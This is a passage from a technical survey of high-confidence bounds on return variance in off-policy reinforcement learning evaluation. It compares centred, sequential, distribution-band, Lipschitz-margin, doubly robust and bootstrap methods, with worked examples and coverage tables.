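Suppose the analyst gives 0.025 of the failure probability to the weighted squares and 0.0125 to each end of the mean's interval. With Hoeffding's inequality, the error in the mean, d, is 0.0266, and d² is only 0.0007. In the two-moment interval, the same error was multiplied by 2μ and contributed 0.039 to the error in the variance. When the centre a is not exactly μ, the multiplier is about 2|μ − a| instead of 2|μ|, so a roughly correct centre removes most of that contribution.

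The table gives one-sided bounds at δ = 0.05 with 10,000 episodes. The two-moment bounds in the second row use the tail switch, and so does the interval for the mean in the centred lower bound.

| Inequality | Two-moment lower | Centred lower | Two-moment upper | Centred upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −0.029 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 0.044 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0.034 |

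The empirical Bernstein inequality works especially well on centred squares because their variance under β is only 0.0007, compared with 0.33 for ρG².

### Choosing the centre

A poor centre makes the upper bound looser but not invalid. The next table shows the effect in the example, using Hoeffding's inequality.

| Centre a | Cost (μ − a)² | Half-width | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5476 | 0.0220 | 0.602 |
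| 0.5 | 0.0576 | 0.0055 | 0.096 |
| 0.65 | 0.0081 | 0.0093 | 0.050 |
| 0.70 | 0.0016 | 0.0108 | 0.045 |
| 0.74 | 0 | 0.0121 | 0.044 |
| 0.80 | 0.0036 | 0.0141 | 0.050 |

Any centre between 0.65 and 0.80 gives a bound of about 0.05 or less. A centre of 0.5, the behaviour policy's mean return, gives a slightly worse bound than the two-moment route. The behaviour policy's mean is therefore a good centre only if the new policy is likely to perform similarly.

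The centre can come from earlier records, a simulator or a small held-out part of the data. If the analyst sets aside one twentieth of the episodes, as Thomas and colleagues did for their truncation threshold, there are 500 episodes to estimate μ. The average weighted return then has a mean squared error of 0.49/500, or about 0.001, which is the expected amount that using it as the centre adds to the mean squared deviation. The self-normalised estimate has a mean squared error of about 0.00002 in this example, and its bias does not affect coverage. With this centre and the other 9,500 episodes, the upper bound is about 0.045.

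The proof of guaranteed coverage assumes a fixed centre, so it does not apply if the analyst centres the returns at their own sample mean. This choice also makes the result slightly too low on average, because in any sample the average of ρ(G − a)² is smallest when a is that sample's self-normalised mean. In the example, the shortfall is only about one millionth with 10,000 episodes.

The analyst can use every episode for both purposes. The true mean μ is a constant, so the upper bound centred at μ is valid, but the analyst can't compute it. The analyst can instead compute the upper bound for every centre in the mean's confidence interval and report the largest. In the example, splitting δ = 0.05 equally between the mean's interval and the weighted squares gives an upper bound of about 0.047, slightly worse than the bound from holding out 500 episodes.

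Centring is hard to combine with step-by-step weights. Subtracting a from the first reward and using coupled-decision importance sampling can make the coupled sum negative, which truncation does not allow. Shifting all rewards to make them non-negative would move the centre to the minimum return and undo the benefit.

### Maurer and Pontil's bound for unweighted data

When π itself generated the data, there are no importance ratios, and bounds designed specifically for variances are available. Maurer and Pontil proved one as a step towards their empirical Bernstein bound for the mean, to control the error in the sample variance. For n independent observations between 0 and 1 with variance σ² and sample variance V, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

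σ ≤ √V + √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 1) ).

Replacing the plus sign with a minus gives a lower bound, also with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof uses a property called self-bounding. Replacing one observation can lower nV by at most 1, and the squares of these possible reductions, summed over all the observations, come to at most nV · n/(n − 1). A small sample variance is therefore also a stable one. This leads to the inequality

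Pr(σ² − V > s) ≤ exp( −(n − 1)s² / (2σ²) ).

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for s shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

σ² − σ√( 2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 1) ) ≤ V.

Completing the square in σ and simplifying gives the bound above.

The half-width for σ depends only on n and δ. At δ = 0.05 it is 0.246 with 100 observations and 0.0245 with 10,000. A standard deviation on this range cannot exceed 0.5, so 100 observations give little information about σ. With 10,000 episodes from π in the two-action example, the upper bound on the variance would be (0.18 + 0.0245)², or about 0.042. The centred empirical Bernstein bound of 0.034 is tighter, even though its data come from β.

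The bound is loose because it in effect allows the variance of the squared deviations (X − μ)² to be as large as σ². In the example, σ² is 0.0324, but the variance of the squared deviations under π is 0.0075.

### Running estimates of the mean

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas estimate the variance of the squared deviations from the data. They process the observations in order and centre each X_i at an estimate μ̂_i that uses only earlier observations. Given the past, μ̂_i is a constant, so the fixed-centre identity holds for each observation:

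E[(X_i − μ̂_i)² | past] = σ² + (μ̂_i − μ)².

This makes held-out data unnecessary. The observations can be dependent, as long as each has the same mean and variance given the earlier ones.

The method gives each observation a weight λ_i, which has nothing to do with importance ratios and works like a gambler's stake. Let D be the weighted average of the squared deviations (X_i − μ̂_i)², and E the average of the squared errors (μ̂_i − μ)² with the same weights. The radius is

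R = [ ln(1/δ) + Σ ψ(λ_i) · ((X_i − μ̂_i)² − σ̂_i²)² ] / Σ λ_i,

where σ̂_i² is a running estimate of the variance and ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ, which is about λ²/2 for small λ. Larger weights reduce the contribution of ln(1/δ) but increase that of the scatter. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas therefore set each weight from a running estimate of the scatter, giving smaller weights when the squared deviations vary more.

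With probability at least 1 − δ, σ² is at most D − E + R. E is unknown but never negative, so dropping it gives the upper bound D + R.

For the lower bound, σ² ≥ D − E − R, so E needs an upper limit. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas get one from Bennett's inequality, which bounds the error in each running mean by an expression that contains the unknown σ². Instead of estimating σ² separately, they keep it as an unknown. Squaring and averaging the error bounds gives

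E ≤ C₀ + C₁σ² + C₂σ⁴,

where the three coefficients can be calculated from the data and the failure probability. Substituting this into the lower bound and rearranging gives

C₂σ⁴ + (1 + C₁)σ² ≥ D − R − C₀.

The left side increases with σ², so the lower bound is the value of σ² at which the two sides are equal:

L = [ −(1 + C₁) + √( (1 + C₁)² + 4C₂(D − R − C₀) ) ] / (2C₂).

If D − R − C₀ is not positive, the lower bound is vacuous. The earliest observations, for which the mean's estimated error bound is above 1, get zero weight.

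The lower bound has to divide δ between the mean and the squared deviations. In their large-sample analysis, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas give δ/ln n to the mean and the rest to the squared deviations. With 10,000 observations and δ = 0.05, the shares are 0.0054 and 0.0446. A shrinking share is enough for the mean because its error enters the bound only as a square and soon becomes negligible. At this sample size, the leading term for the squared deviations is about 2% wider than if they received all of δ, compared with 11% wider under an equal split. The 2% increase shrinks to zero as n grows.

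### What "sharp" means, and the simulations

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas call a variance interval sharp if the leading term of its width matches that of Bernstein's inequality for an analyst who already knows μ and the variance of (X − μ)². For each one-sided bound, this term is

√( 2 Var((X − μ)²) ln(1/δ) / n ).

They prove that both of their bounds match it, including the constant, under the additional assumption that the variance of the squared deviations is the same for every observation. Coverage does not depend on this assumption. A sharp bound is still not the narrowest possible, since at δ = 0.05 a bound based on the normal approximation would have a half-width about a third smaller in large samples, though without guaranteed coverage.

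They simulated data from a uniform distribution and two beta distributions: Beta(2, 6), which is skewed towards zero, and Beta(5, 5), which is symmetric. They averaged the bounds on the standard deviation over 100 runs at δ = 0.05. For all three distributions, their bounds were tighter than both Maurer and Pontil's and those from the two-moment route.

The leading terms give the size of the advantage with enough data. For the skewed beta distribution, Maurer and Pontil's half-width is about 9.5 times the sharp one, and the two-moment half-width is about 5.4 times, before any division of δ. For the symmetric beta distribution, both are about 11 times the sharp half-width. The two-moment method does better on the skewed data because the mean is closer to zero, so squaring adds less unnecessary variation.

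### Why these bounds do not carry over directly

Applying either variance bound to the weighted returns ρG would bound their variance under β, not σ². This can produce an upper bound that is always below σ². For example, if the behaviour policy chooses the first action with probability 0.973, both weighted returns equal 0.74 and their sample variance is always zero. The largest ratio is 3.7, so with 10,000 episodes Maurer and Pontil's upper bound on the standard deviation would be 3.7 × 0.0245, or 0.09. Squaring this gives a variance bound of 0.008, about a quarter of the true 0.0324, and more data would lower it further.

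The importance weights can instead be applied to the squared deviations. If a_i is a running centre computed from earlier episodes, then ρ_i(G_i − a_i)² has mean σ² + (μ − a_i)² given those episodes, which is never less than the variance σ². To test a candidate variance v, a gambler can bet that these weighted squares will average less than v. If v is the true variance, the bet is at best fair. As with betting on a mean, the candidates that are not rejected give an upper bound with guaranteed coverage, and the bound uses every episode.

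This requires a known maximum for the weighted squares. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which evaluates causal claims about the inner workings of neural networks, handles weights by dividing each weighted observation by the largest possible weight, betting on the mean of the resulting values between 0 and 1, and scaling the interval back. The interval's width then adapts to how much the weighted observations vary, but the largest weight still limits the size of the bets. In the ten-step example with ratios up to 10¹⁰ and a centre of 0.5, a gambler would need about 30 billion episodes to rule out even a variance of 0.25, the largest possible value.

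Switching the tail removes the need for a known maximum ratio but gives up much of the benefit of centring. The analyst truncates ρ(ξ − (G − a)²), where ξ is the largest possible value of (G − a)². This brings back the variation from ρ that centring had almost eliminated. In the two-action example, the standard deviation of the observations rises from 0.026 to 0.46, and the empirical Bernstein upper bound rises from 0.034 to 0.046. If the ten-step record contains no episodes that π could produce, the upper bound is ξ. The smallest possible ξ is 0.25, when a is the middle of the range, so the bound is no tighter than the one Popoviciu's inequality gives without any data.

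The quadratic for the lower bound also fails with weighted data. It requires the error in the mean to depend on σ², the variance the analyst wants to bound. With weighted returns, that error depends instead on the variance of ρG, which is 0.49 in the example, so the analyst needs a separate interval for the mean.

Rejection sampling, a standard simulation technique, lets the analyst use the unweighted bounds unchanged. The analyst keeps each recorded episode with probability ρ/ρ_max, where ρ_max is the largest possible ratio. The kept episodes are an ordinary sample from π and make up, on average, a fraction 1/ρ_max of the record. In the two-action example, the analyst keeps every episode with the first action and about a ninth of those with the second, or about 5,600 of 10,000 episodes. The leading term of the sharp half-width would then be 0.0028. But with a maximum ratio of 10¹⁰, the analyst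 would almost certainly keep nothing.

### Recent work on weighted data

Two papers from 2026 address parts of the problem. In *On Nonasymptotic Confidence Intervals for Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Sandoval, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) study trials in which each of n participants has the same small probability p of receiving a treatment. The widths of earlier Hoeffding-style intervals with guaranteed coverage depended on an effective sample size of np², while the widths of intervals based on the normal approximation depended on np. With 10,000 participants and p = 0.01, the effective sample sizes are 1 and 100. Sandoval and colleagues construct intervals with guaranteed coverage whose widths depend on np, and prove that this rate cannot be improved.

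The paper's intervals are for average treatment effects, not variances. When participants are drawn independently from one population and all have the same chance of treatment, bounding the variance is easier because the treated participants are an ordinary sample of treated outcomes, so the unweighted variance bounds apply. The paper does not cover the difficult case for reinforcement learning, in which ratios differ between episodes and multiply over many steps.

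Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, derive high-confidence bounds for a broad class of risk measures, including the variance, from importance-weighted data with no upper limit on the weights. The bounds remain finite even if β never takes some of the actions that π would take. However, they apply only when each episode has a single decision, the candidate policy always chooses the same action in a given situation, and the behaviour probabilities are known.

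Wan and colleagues conclude that, as the amount of data grows, the error in learning a policy under such a risk measure shrinks no more slowly than it does for the mean. The intervals at a given sample size may still be wider. Their method does not require choosing a centre, because it estimates the whole distribution of rewards and derives the variance bound from the error in that estimate.

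## Variance bounds from the whole return distribution

An analyst can also bound the distribution of returns first and derive the variance from it. The cumulative distribution function F gives, for each value ν, the probability that the new policy's return is at most ν:

F(ν) = Pr_π(G ≤ ν).

In the two-action example, F(x) is 0 for x < 0.2, 0.1 for 0.2 ≤ x < 0.8, and 1 for x ≥ 0.8. A confidence band is a pair of curves, F₋ and F₊, that enclose the whole of F with probability at least 1 − δ. If the band contains F, then σ² lies between the smallest and largest variances of the distributions inside the band. The interval between these two variances therefore contains σ² with probability at least 1 − δ.

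### The smallest and largest variance in a band

Romano and Wolf worked out both extremes for ordinary data, which here means episodes that π itself generated. Their band takes the empirical distribution, the fraction of observed returns at or below each ν, and adds and subtracts the same amount ε everywhere. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, in the form used by *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025), gives

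ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.0136. Romano and Wolf use the exact distribution of the largest gap between the two curves, which gives almost the same value. (Their printed formula for the curves omits a division by √n, although their definition of the band includes it.)

The search for the extremes relies on an identity for returns between 0 and 1. For any constant a,

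E_π[(G − a)²] = (1 − a)² − 2 ∫₀¹ (ν − a) F(ν) dν.

Lowering F to the left of a, or raising it to the right, reduces the mean squared deviation from a. Take any distribution in the band and let a be its mean. A second distribution that follows F₋ up to a and then jumps to F₊ has a mean squared deviation from a no larger than the first distribution's variance. Its own variance is no larger either, because a distribution's mean squared deviation is smallest around its own mean. The smallest variance therefore belongs to a distribution that jumps from F₋ to F₊ at a single point, putting as much probability there as the band allows. Romano and Wolf show that the best jump point is the mean of the resulting distribution. Only one point has this property, and bisection can find it.

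The curve with the largest variance has the opposite shape. It follows F₊ on the left, stays flat at some level p, and then follows F₋ on the right, which pushes probability into both tails. Ideally, p puts the two ends of the flat section equally far from the mean, but such a level does not always exist because the ends can move only from one observed return to another. Romano and Wolf's algorithm tries every level at which the band has a step and then adjusts the best one if that increases the variance.

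In the two-action example, suppose that π generated the 10,000 episodes and that the empirical distribution matches F. The variances in the band range from 0.028 to 0.041, and the true value is 0.0324. This interval is usable but wider than necessary. In the same setting, the sharp intervals of Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas have a half-width of about 0.0023 to leading order.

Romano and Wolf prove that the interval's length shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the best possible rate. The interval is wider than necessary partly because the band has the same width everywhere. The identity above weights an error in F in proportion to its distance from a, so errors in the tails matter most. The empirical distribution is also most accurate in the tails, but a band of constant half-width ε is no narrower there. *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality* (Bartl and Mendelson, 2023)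 proves that a band can narrow towards both tails, with a half-width proportional to the square root of the smaller of F and 1 − F. The theorem leaves two constants unspecified, so an analyst cannot compute an interval from it directly.

### Weighting the distribution

The reweighting identity extends the method to data from β. Let 1{G ≤ ν} equal 1 if the return is at most ν and 0 otherwise. Its mean under π is F(ν), so the identity gives F(ν) = E_β[ρ · 1{G ≤ ν}]. In *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, Chandak and colleagues estimate F by the corresponding sample average:

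F̂(ν) = (1/n) Σᵢ ρᵢ · 1{Gᵢ ≤ ν}.

This estimate is unbiased at every ν, but it need not be a proper distribution function. For example, if β takes the first action in six of ten episodes, F̂ is 0.08 between 0.2 and 0.8 and then rises to 1.16.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality does not apply to F̂ because it assumes identically distributed observations and steps of equal height that add up to 1. Importance weighting makes the steps unequal, their total can differ from 1, and the episodes may come from several behaviour policies.

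Chandak and colleagues therefore choose K values of ν, κ₁ to κ_K, which they call key points. At each one, F(κᵢ) is the mean of ρ · 1{G ≤ κᵢ}, so any method for bounding a mean from weighted data will work. They use the truncated bound of Thomas and colleagues. If the interval at κᵢ fails with probability at most δᵢ, and the δᵢ sum to at most δ, then by the union bound all K intervals hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

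The rest of the band follows from two facts about distribution functions. First, F never decreases, so a lower bound at κᵢ holds everywhere to its right and an upper bound holds everywhere to its left. Second, F lies between 0 and 1, is 0 below G_min and reaches 1 at G_max. Between the limits of the range, this gives

F₋(ν) is the highest lower bound at any key point κᵢ ≤ ν, or 0 if there is no such point. F₊(ν) is the lowest upper bound at any key point κᵢ ≥ ν, or 1 if there is no such point.

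Romano and Wolf's search for the extreme variances needs only the two curves, so it works on this band without any changes.

Suppose the analyst used earlier data to place key points at 0.2 and 0.8 and immediately below each. Four one-sided bounds, each with δ = 0.0125, are enough to build the band. With 10,000 episodes from β, the empirical Bernstein inequality gives the following band, assuming as before that sample averages equal their true values.

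| Return ν | F(ν) | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0 | 0 to 0.002 |
| From 0.2 to just below 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.095 to 0.105 |
| From 0.8 to just below 1 | 1 | 0.998 to 1 |

The distribution with the largest variance, 0.035, puts probability 0.002 at each of 0 and 1, 0.103 at 0.2 and the rest at 0.8. The one with the smallest variance, 0.031, moves a probability of 0.011 to its own mean, 0.743. The two-moment interval from the same inequality, with the tail switch, was [0.015, 0.050], about nine times as wide as [0.031, 0.035].

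These numbers depend on which of two weightings the analyst chooses at each key point. The analyst can average ρ · 1{G ≤ ν}, or average ρ · 1{G > ν} and subtract the result from 1 (the tail switch with ξ = 1). At ν = 0.8, the first average has a variance of 0.64 per episode because it is the average of ρ, while every term in the second is zero. Between 0.2 and 0.8 the first is much better, with a variance of 0.01 against 0.81. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, propose using whichever estimate has the lower sample variance at each point. Their guarantee for this combination requires a large enough sample, but an analyst who makes the choice on held-out episodes can use the ordinary bounds.

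### Where to put the key points, and how many

The example is favourable because returns take only two values and the key points are exactly at those values. With key points at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 instead, the estimates of F would be just as accurate, but the variance interval would be [0.021, 0.094]. The band would allow probability below 0.25 to move to 0 and probability above 0.75 to move to 1. Even unlimited data would lower the upper end only to 0.09.

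Chandak and colleagues use 5% of the episodes to choose where to place the key points and how to divide δ, by minimising the area between the two curves. They then compute the bounds from the other 95%. Minimising the area gives all errors in F equal weight, although the variance is more sensitive to errors far from the mean. They also describe a version that optimises the bound on a single quantity, which suits an analyst who only wants an upper limit on σ².

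In their experiments, K is the logarithm of the number of episodes, or about 9 for 10,000 episodes. They keep K small because every additional key point leaves less failure probability for the others. But a small K can make the variance bounds loose when returns are spread over the whole range. Suppose returns are uniform between 0 and 1 and F is known exactly at nine evenly spaced points. The variance could still be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.11. With 99 points, it would have to be between 0.081 and 0.086, and the extra points would widen each Hoeffding interval by only about 19%. If K grows only as ln n, the variance interval for such returns shrinks only as 1/ln n, however accurate the individual bounds are. To match the 1/√n rate, K has to grow roughly in proportion to √n, which makes it harder to search for good locations.

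Long episodes are still a problem. In the ten-step example, the record almost certainly contains no episode that π would produce, so every weighted indicator is zero. The band then spans 0 to 1 at every ν inside the range, and the variance interval is [0, 0.25].

### What one band can bound

With probability at least 1 − δ, F lies entirely inside the band, and the bounds on every quantity derived from F then hold together, so δ needs no further division. For returns between 0 and 1, the mean is 1 minus the area under F, so F₊ gives its lower bound and F₋ its upper bound. The bounds on a quantile, such as the median, are the points where the two curves reach the required probability. In the two-action example, the same band gives a mean return between 0.736 and 0.744 and a median of exactly 0.8.

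The search considers only complete distributions, so the mean and second moment in each calculation come from the same distribution. This rules out the impossible pairs that the two-moment interval allows. Every distribution in a band has a nonnegative variance that satisfies the Popoviciu and Bhatia–Davis inequalities, so the analyst never needs to clip the result.

Chandak and colleagues found that the band often needed much less data than the two-moment method to bound the variance. The impossible pairs of moments are a more convincing explanation than the one Chandak and colleagues suggest, which is that the squared mean depends on the square of ρ, whereas the band uses only ρ. The two-moment method does not average ρ² either, because it bounds the average of ρG and then squares the resulting interval.

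The bound is still somewhat loose because the search does not account for how errors at different key points are related. The distribution with the largest variance reaches the upper limit of the band on the left and the lower limit on the right, although the data may make both errors unlikely to occur together.

The upper variance bound usually converges more slowly than the lower one because it depends on how much probability the band allows near G_min and G_max, and limiting F to between 0 and 1 does not reduce that amount. The lower bound uses the other two edges of the band, which these limits cut off almost immediately.

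### From an error in the distribution to an error in the variance

An analyst can compute the variance of the estimated distribution and add a margin for error, instead of searching the band. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) developed this approach in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* for problems with a single decision per episode, made after observing context such as a patient's test results. The margin relies on the variance being L-Lipschitz, which means that changing the distribution function by at most ε everywhere changes the variance by at most Lε. If the estimate F̂ is within ε of F at every ν with probability at least 1 − δ, then the variance of F̂ is within Lε of σ² with at least the same probability.

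For returns between 0 and D, Huang and colleagues prove that L = 3D² is large enough. Since shifting the returns does not change the variance, this becomes

L = 3(G_max − G_min)²

for any known range. They prove it by bounding the change in the second moment by D²ε and the change in the squared mean by 2D²ε, and adding the two. This is the dependency problem again, because the proof treats the two changes as if they were unrelated.

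Romano and Wolf's identity leads to a constant a third as large. On the range from 0 to 1, let a be the mean of the estimated distribution and σ̂² its variance. The variance σ² is at most the mean squared deviation from a under F, so

σ² ≤ σ̂² + 2 ∫₀¹ (ν − a)(F̂(ν) − F(ν)) dν ≤ σ̂² + ε(a² + (1 − a)²) ≤ σ̂² + ε.

Exchanging the roles of F and F̂ gives σ̂² ≤ σ² + ε. So L = (G_max − G_min)² is enough, and no smaller constant works for every distribution. For example, if all the probability is at 0, moving a small amount ε of it to 1 raises the variance from 0 to ε(1 − ε), which is almost ε.

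Huang and colleagues also derived a value of ε for importance-weighted data that holds at every ν at once, without key points. With the estimate clipped at 1, and with ρ_max as the largest possible ratio, it is

ε = 4ρ_max ln(4/δ)/n + 2√( 2 E_β[ρ²] ln(4/δ) / n ).

In the two-action example, E_β[ρ²] is 1.64, so ε = 0.079 with 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05. The table shows the resulting variance intervals when the estimated distribution equals the true one.

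| Method, using the same ε | Variance interval |
|---|---|
| Margin with L = 3 | [−0.205, 0.269] |
| Margin with L = 1 | [−0.047, 0.111] |
| Search of the band | [0.007, 0.078] |

With L = 3, both ends of the interval are vacuous. The search never gives looser bounds than the margin, because every distribution in the band is within ε of the estimate. Its bounds are tighter here partly because it keeps F between 0 and 1, and partly because a worst-case constant has to allow for a mean at the edge of the range. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) defines global Lipschitz constants and local ones, which apply only near the estimated distribution. It also defines the distributions that maximise and minimise a risk measure within a given distance of the estimate. In the example, the factor a² + (1 − a)² acts as a local constant of about 0.62 and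 lowers the upper bound from 0.111 to 0.081, close to the result of the full search.

The margin is still useful for proofs and quick calculations. It implies, for instance, that the error in the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when ε does. It also gives a limit on how much the variance bound loosens to allow for a change in the environment, which reweighting cannot correct. Chandak and colleagues show that if the change moves the distribution function by at most a known amount η at any point, widening the band by η on each side restores coverage. Suppose future patients match those in the record, except for up to 2% who may respond in any way. Then η is 0.02, and the upper variance bound for returns between 0 and 1 rises by at most 0.02.

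### Adding a model of the environment

Much of the error in F̂ comes from the randomness of β's actions. A model of the environment, such as a simulator or a regression fitted to past data, can remove some of it. Let M(ν | x, a) be the model's probability that the return is at most ν after action a in context x, and let M(ν | x, π) be its average over the actions that π would choose. The doubly robust estimate of Huang and colleagues averages

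M(ν | x, π) + ρ · (1{G ≤ ν} − M(ν | x, a))

over the episodes. The first term is the model's prediction and the second corrects it with the data. The estimate is unbiased even if the model is wrong, because the average of ρ · M(ν | x, a) under β equals that of M(ν | x, π), so the model's errors cancel. The name comes from the case where the analyst has to estimate β's action probabilities. The estimate then still converges to the right answer if either the model or the estimated probabilities do.

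In the two-action example, F is 0.1 at ν = 0.5, and the ordinary weighted indicator has a variance of 0.01 per episode. If the model correctly predicts that only the second action gives a return below 0.5, every episode yields exactly 0.1 and the variance is zero. If the model instead predicts a return below 0.5 with probability 0.7 for the second action, the variance is 0.0009. But a bad model that predicted such a return with probability 0.5 for the first action would raise the variance to about 0.20, twenty times that of the ordinary estimate.

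Huang and colleagues tested the method by turning two classification data sets into decision problems. On one, where the model was fairly accurate, the doubly robust estimate needed about a tenth as much data as importance sampling to reach the same error in F. On the other, the model was poor at first and the doubly robust estimate did worse than importance sampling with small samples, but it overtook importance sampling as the model improved.

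The confidence bounds do not yet reflect this advantage. The doubly robust estimate can be negative or decrease with ν, so Huang and colleagues replace it by its running maximum and clip it to between 0 and 1. Their bound on the error of the result is

ε = √( 72ρ_max² ln(8√n/δ) / n ),

which is 0.475 in the two-action example, six times the bound for ordinary importance sampling. It does not depend on the accuracy of the model, so a perfect model would not reduce it. They leave a tighter bound as an open problem.

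If the analyst fits the model on separate episodes, the doubly robust terms at each key point κᵢ are independent and have mean F(κᵢ), so the empirical Bernstein inequality applies. The main term of the resulting bound shrinks as the model improves. But the doubly robust correction can be large and positive or large and negative, so truncation is no longer valid and the analyst has to know the largest possible importance ratio.

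The 2022 paper extends the estimate to episodes with many steps. It uses the fact that the return from a state is at most ν exactly when the return from the next state is at most (ν − R)/γ, where R is the reward in between. The method works backwards from the end of the episode, correcting the model's prediction at each step with that step's importance ratio. This reduces the variance due to β's choice of actions, but not the variance due to random rewards and transitions. In experiments with 200-step episodes, including some in a diabetes simulator, the doubly robust estimates of the distribution were more accurate than those from importance sampling. With very few episodes, the model alone was sometimes even more accurate.

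Huang and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any estimator's worst-case expected error in F is at least a constant times √(E_β[ρ²]/n) for large enough samples. Importance sampling matches this rate. In the ten-step example, E_β[ρ²] is 10¹⁰, so tens of billions of episodes might be necessary. A good model can do much better in a particular problem, but Huang and colleagues' error bound for the multi-step estimate still contains the largest one-step ratio raised to the power of the number of steps.

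### Bands and distribution estimates since 2022

Newer bands can replace the key-point construction. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) gives a band for F that holds at every ν and every sample size simultaneously, so an analyst can check it as data arrive and stop at any time. *Time-uniform confidence bands for the CDF under nonstationarity* (2023) allows the distribution of outcomes to change over time and bounds the average distribution over the period. By the mixture formula, the variance of that average distribution is the average of the variances plus the variance of the means over time.

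*Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2026) gives the closest recent result, a band for importance-weighted data that also holds at all sample sizes and all values of ν. It requires only that the weights be non-negative and average 1, with no upper limit. The construction uses both ρ · 1{G ≤ ν} and ρ · 1{G > ν}. If each observation is the return of a whole episode and each weight is that episode's importance ratio, Romano and Wolf's search turns the band into a variance interval with guaranteed coverage, for multi-step episodes as well as single decisions.

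Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, train neural networks to estimate all the quantiles of the return, and conclude that this needs no more data than conventional methods need to estimate the mean. This result concerns the accuracy of the estimate, so an analyst would still need a confidence band to bound the variance.

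*Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives error bounds for individual quantiles. These bounds depend on the inverse of the probability density, so they become extremely large in the tails, where the variance is most sensitive to errors. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) constructs sets intended to contain a single future return with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A 90% set does not limit the other 10% of returns, which could account for most of the variance.

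## Measured coverage and width, with the bootstrap for comparison

Intervals with guaranteed coverage are usually wider than those from the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979 and which does not guarantee coverage. The bootstrap treats the recorded episodes as if they were the whole population and measures how much an estimate varies across random samples drawn from them.

### Resampling the episodes

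Chandak and colleagues apply the bootstrap to the return variance in five steps:

1. Compute the double-sampling estimate σ̂² from the n recorded episodes.
2. Draw n episodes at random from the record, with replacement. Some episodes will appear several times and others not at all, and each keeps its own importance ratio.
3. Compute the estimate again from the resampled record. Repeat the draw many times.
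4. Subtract σ̂² from each resampled estimate, and find the δ/2 and 1 − δ/2 quantiles of these differences, z₋ and z₊.
5. Report the interval [σ̂² − z₊, σ̂² − z₋].

The last step assumes that σ̂² scatters around the true σ² the same way the resampled estimates scatter around σ̂². A simpler version, the percentile bootstrap, uses the quantiles of the resampled estimates as the bounds.

In the two-action example with 10,000 episodes, the 95% bootstrap interval is about [0.023, 0.041] if the sample averages equal their true values. This is roughly half as wide as the best two-moment interval, [0.015, 0.050], but wider than the confidence band's interval, [0.031, 0.035], which also has guaranteed coverage. The bootstrap interval is wider than the band's because it reflects the scatter of the double-sampling estimate, which is noisy. With self-normalised weights, which *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*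 uses for its bootstrap, the bootstrap interval shrinks to about [0.031, 0.033].

However, self-normalised estimates have some bias, which resampling does not remove. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) reports that the coverage of such bootstrap intervals closely follows the accuracy of the underlying estimate, because the intervals share its bias.

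### What the theorem promises

The theorem of Chandak and colleagues assumes that the third moment of the variance estimate is bounded. This is true whenever β gives every action at least some fixed positive probability, because the importance ratios then have a finite maximum. Under this assumption,

Pr(σ² lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − δ − O(n^(−1/2)).

The last term means the shortfall in coverage is at most some constant divided by √n. The theorem gives no value for this constant, which depends on the unknown distribution of the weighted returns. A refined version of the bootstrap, called bias-corrected and accelerated, typically reduces the shortfall to a constant divided by n.

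The constant can be enormous. In the ten-step example the largest ratio is 10¹⁰, so the third moment is bounded and the theorem applies. But a record of 10,000 episodes almost certainly contains only episodes with a ratio of zero. Every resampled estimate is then zero, so the bootstrap interval is the single point 0. If π earned 0 or 1 with equal probability, the true variance would be 0.25, and the interval would contain it in only about one record in a million.

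### Romano and Wolf's objection

Romano and Wolf define a method's coverage level as its lowest coverage over all the distributions under consideration. They point out that this level is zero over a broad class of distributions for the bootstrap and for other methods that are correct only in large samples.

A simple example shows why, even for returns between 0 and 1. Suppose a return is 1 with a tiny probability ε and 0 otherwise. For any sample size, ε can be so small that the sample almost certainly contains only zeros. The bootstrap interval is then the single point 0, but the true variance, ε(1 − ε), is positive. This is consistent with the bootstrap theorem, which applies to a fixed distribution as the sample grows. The missed variance is tiny when π generates the data, but it can be large when β does.

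Romano and Wolf also measured the problem in simulations without importance weights. They drew 1,000 samples in each setting and used 1,000 resamples for each bootstrap interval. The table gives their results at a nominal level of 95%. The "hybrid" bootstrap is the five-step version above, and the guaranteed interval comes from their confidence band.

| Distribution | Observations | Percentile coverage | Hybrid coverage | Guaranteed coverage | Percentile length | Guaranteed length |
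|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10 | 83% | 84% | 100% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Uniform | 60 | 93% | 94% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Triangular | 10 | 78% | 80% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Triangular | 60 | 93% | 92% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 1 with probability 0.05, otherwise 0 | 10 | 40% | 31% | 100% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1 with probability 0.05, otherwise 0 | 60 | 79% | 62% | 100% | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The 40% in the fifth row is also the chance that ten observations include at least one 1. With 60 observations, 95% of samples include a 1, but the bootstrap intervals fall far short of 95% coverage because seeing a 1 once or twice is not enough to estimate its frequency well.

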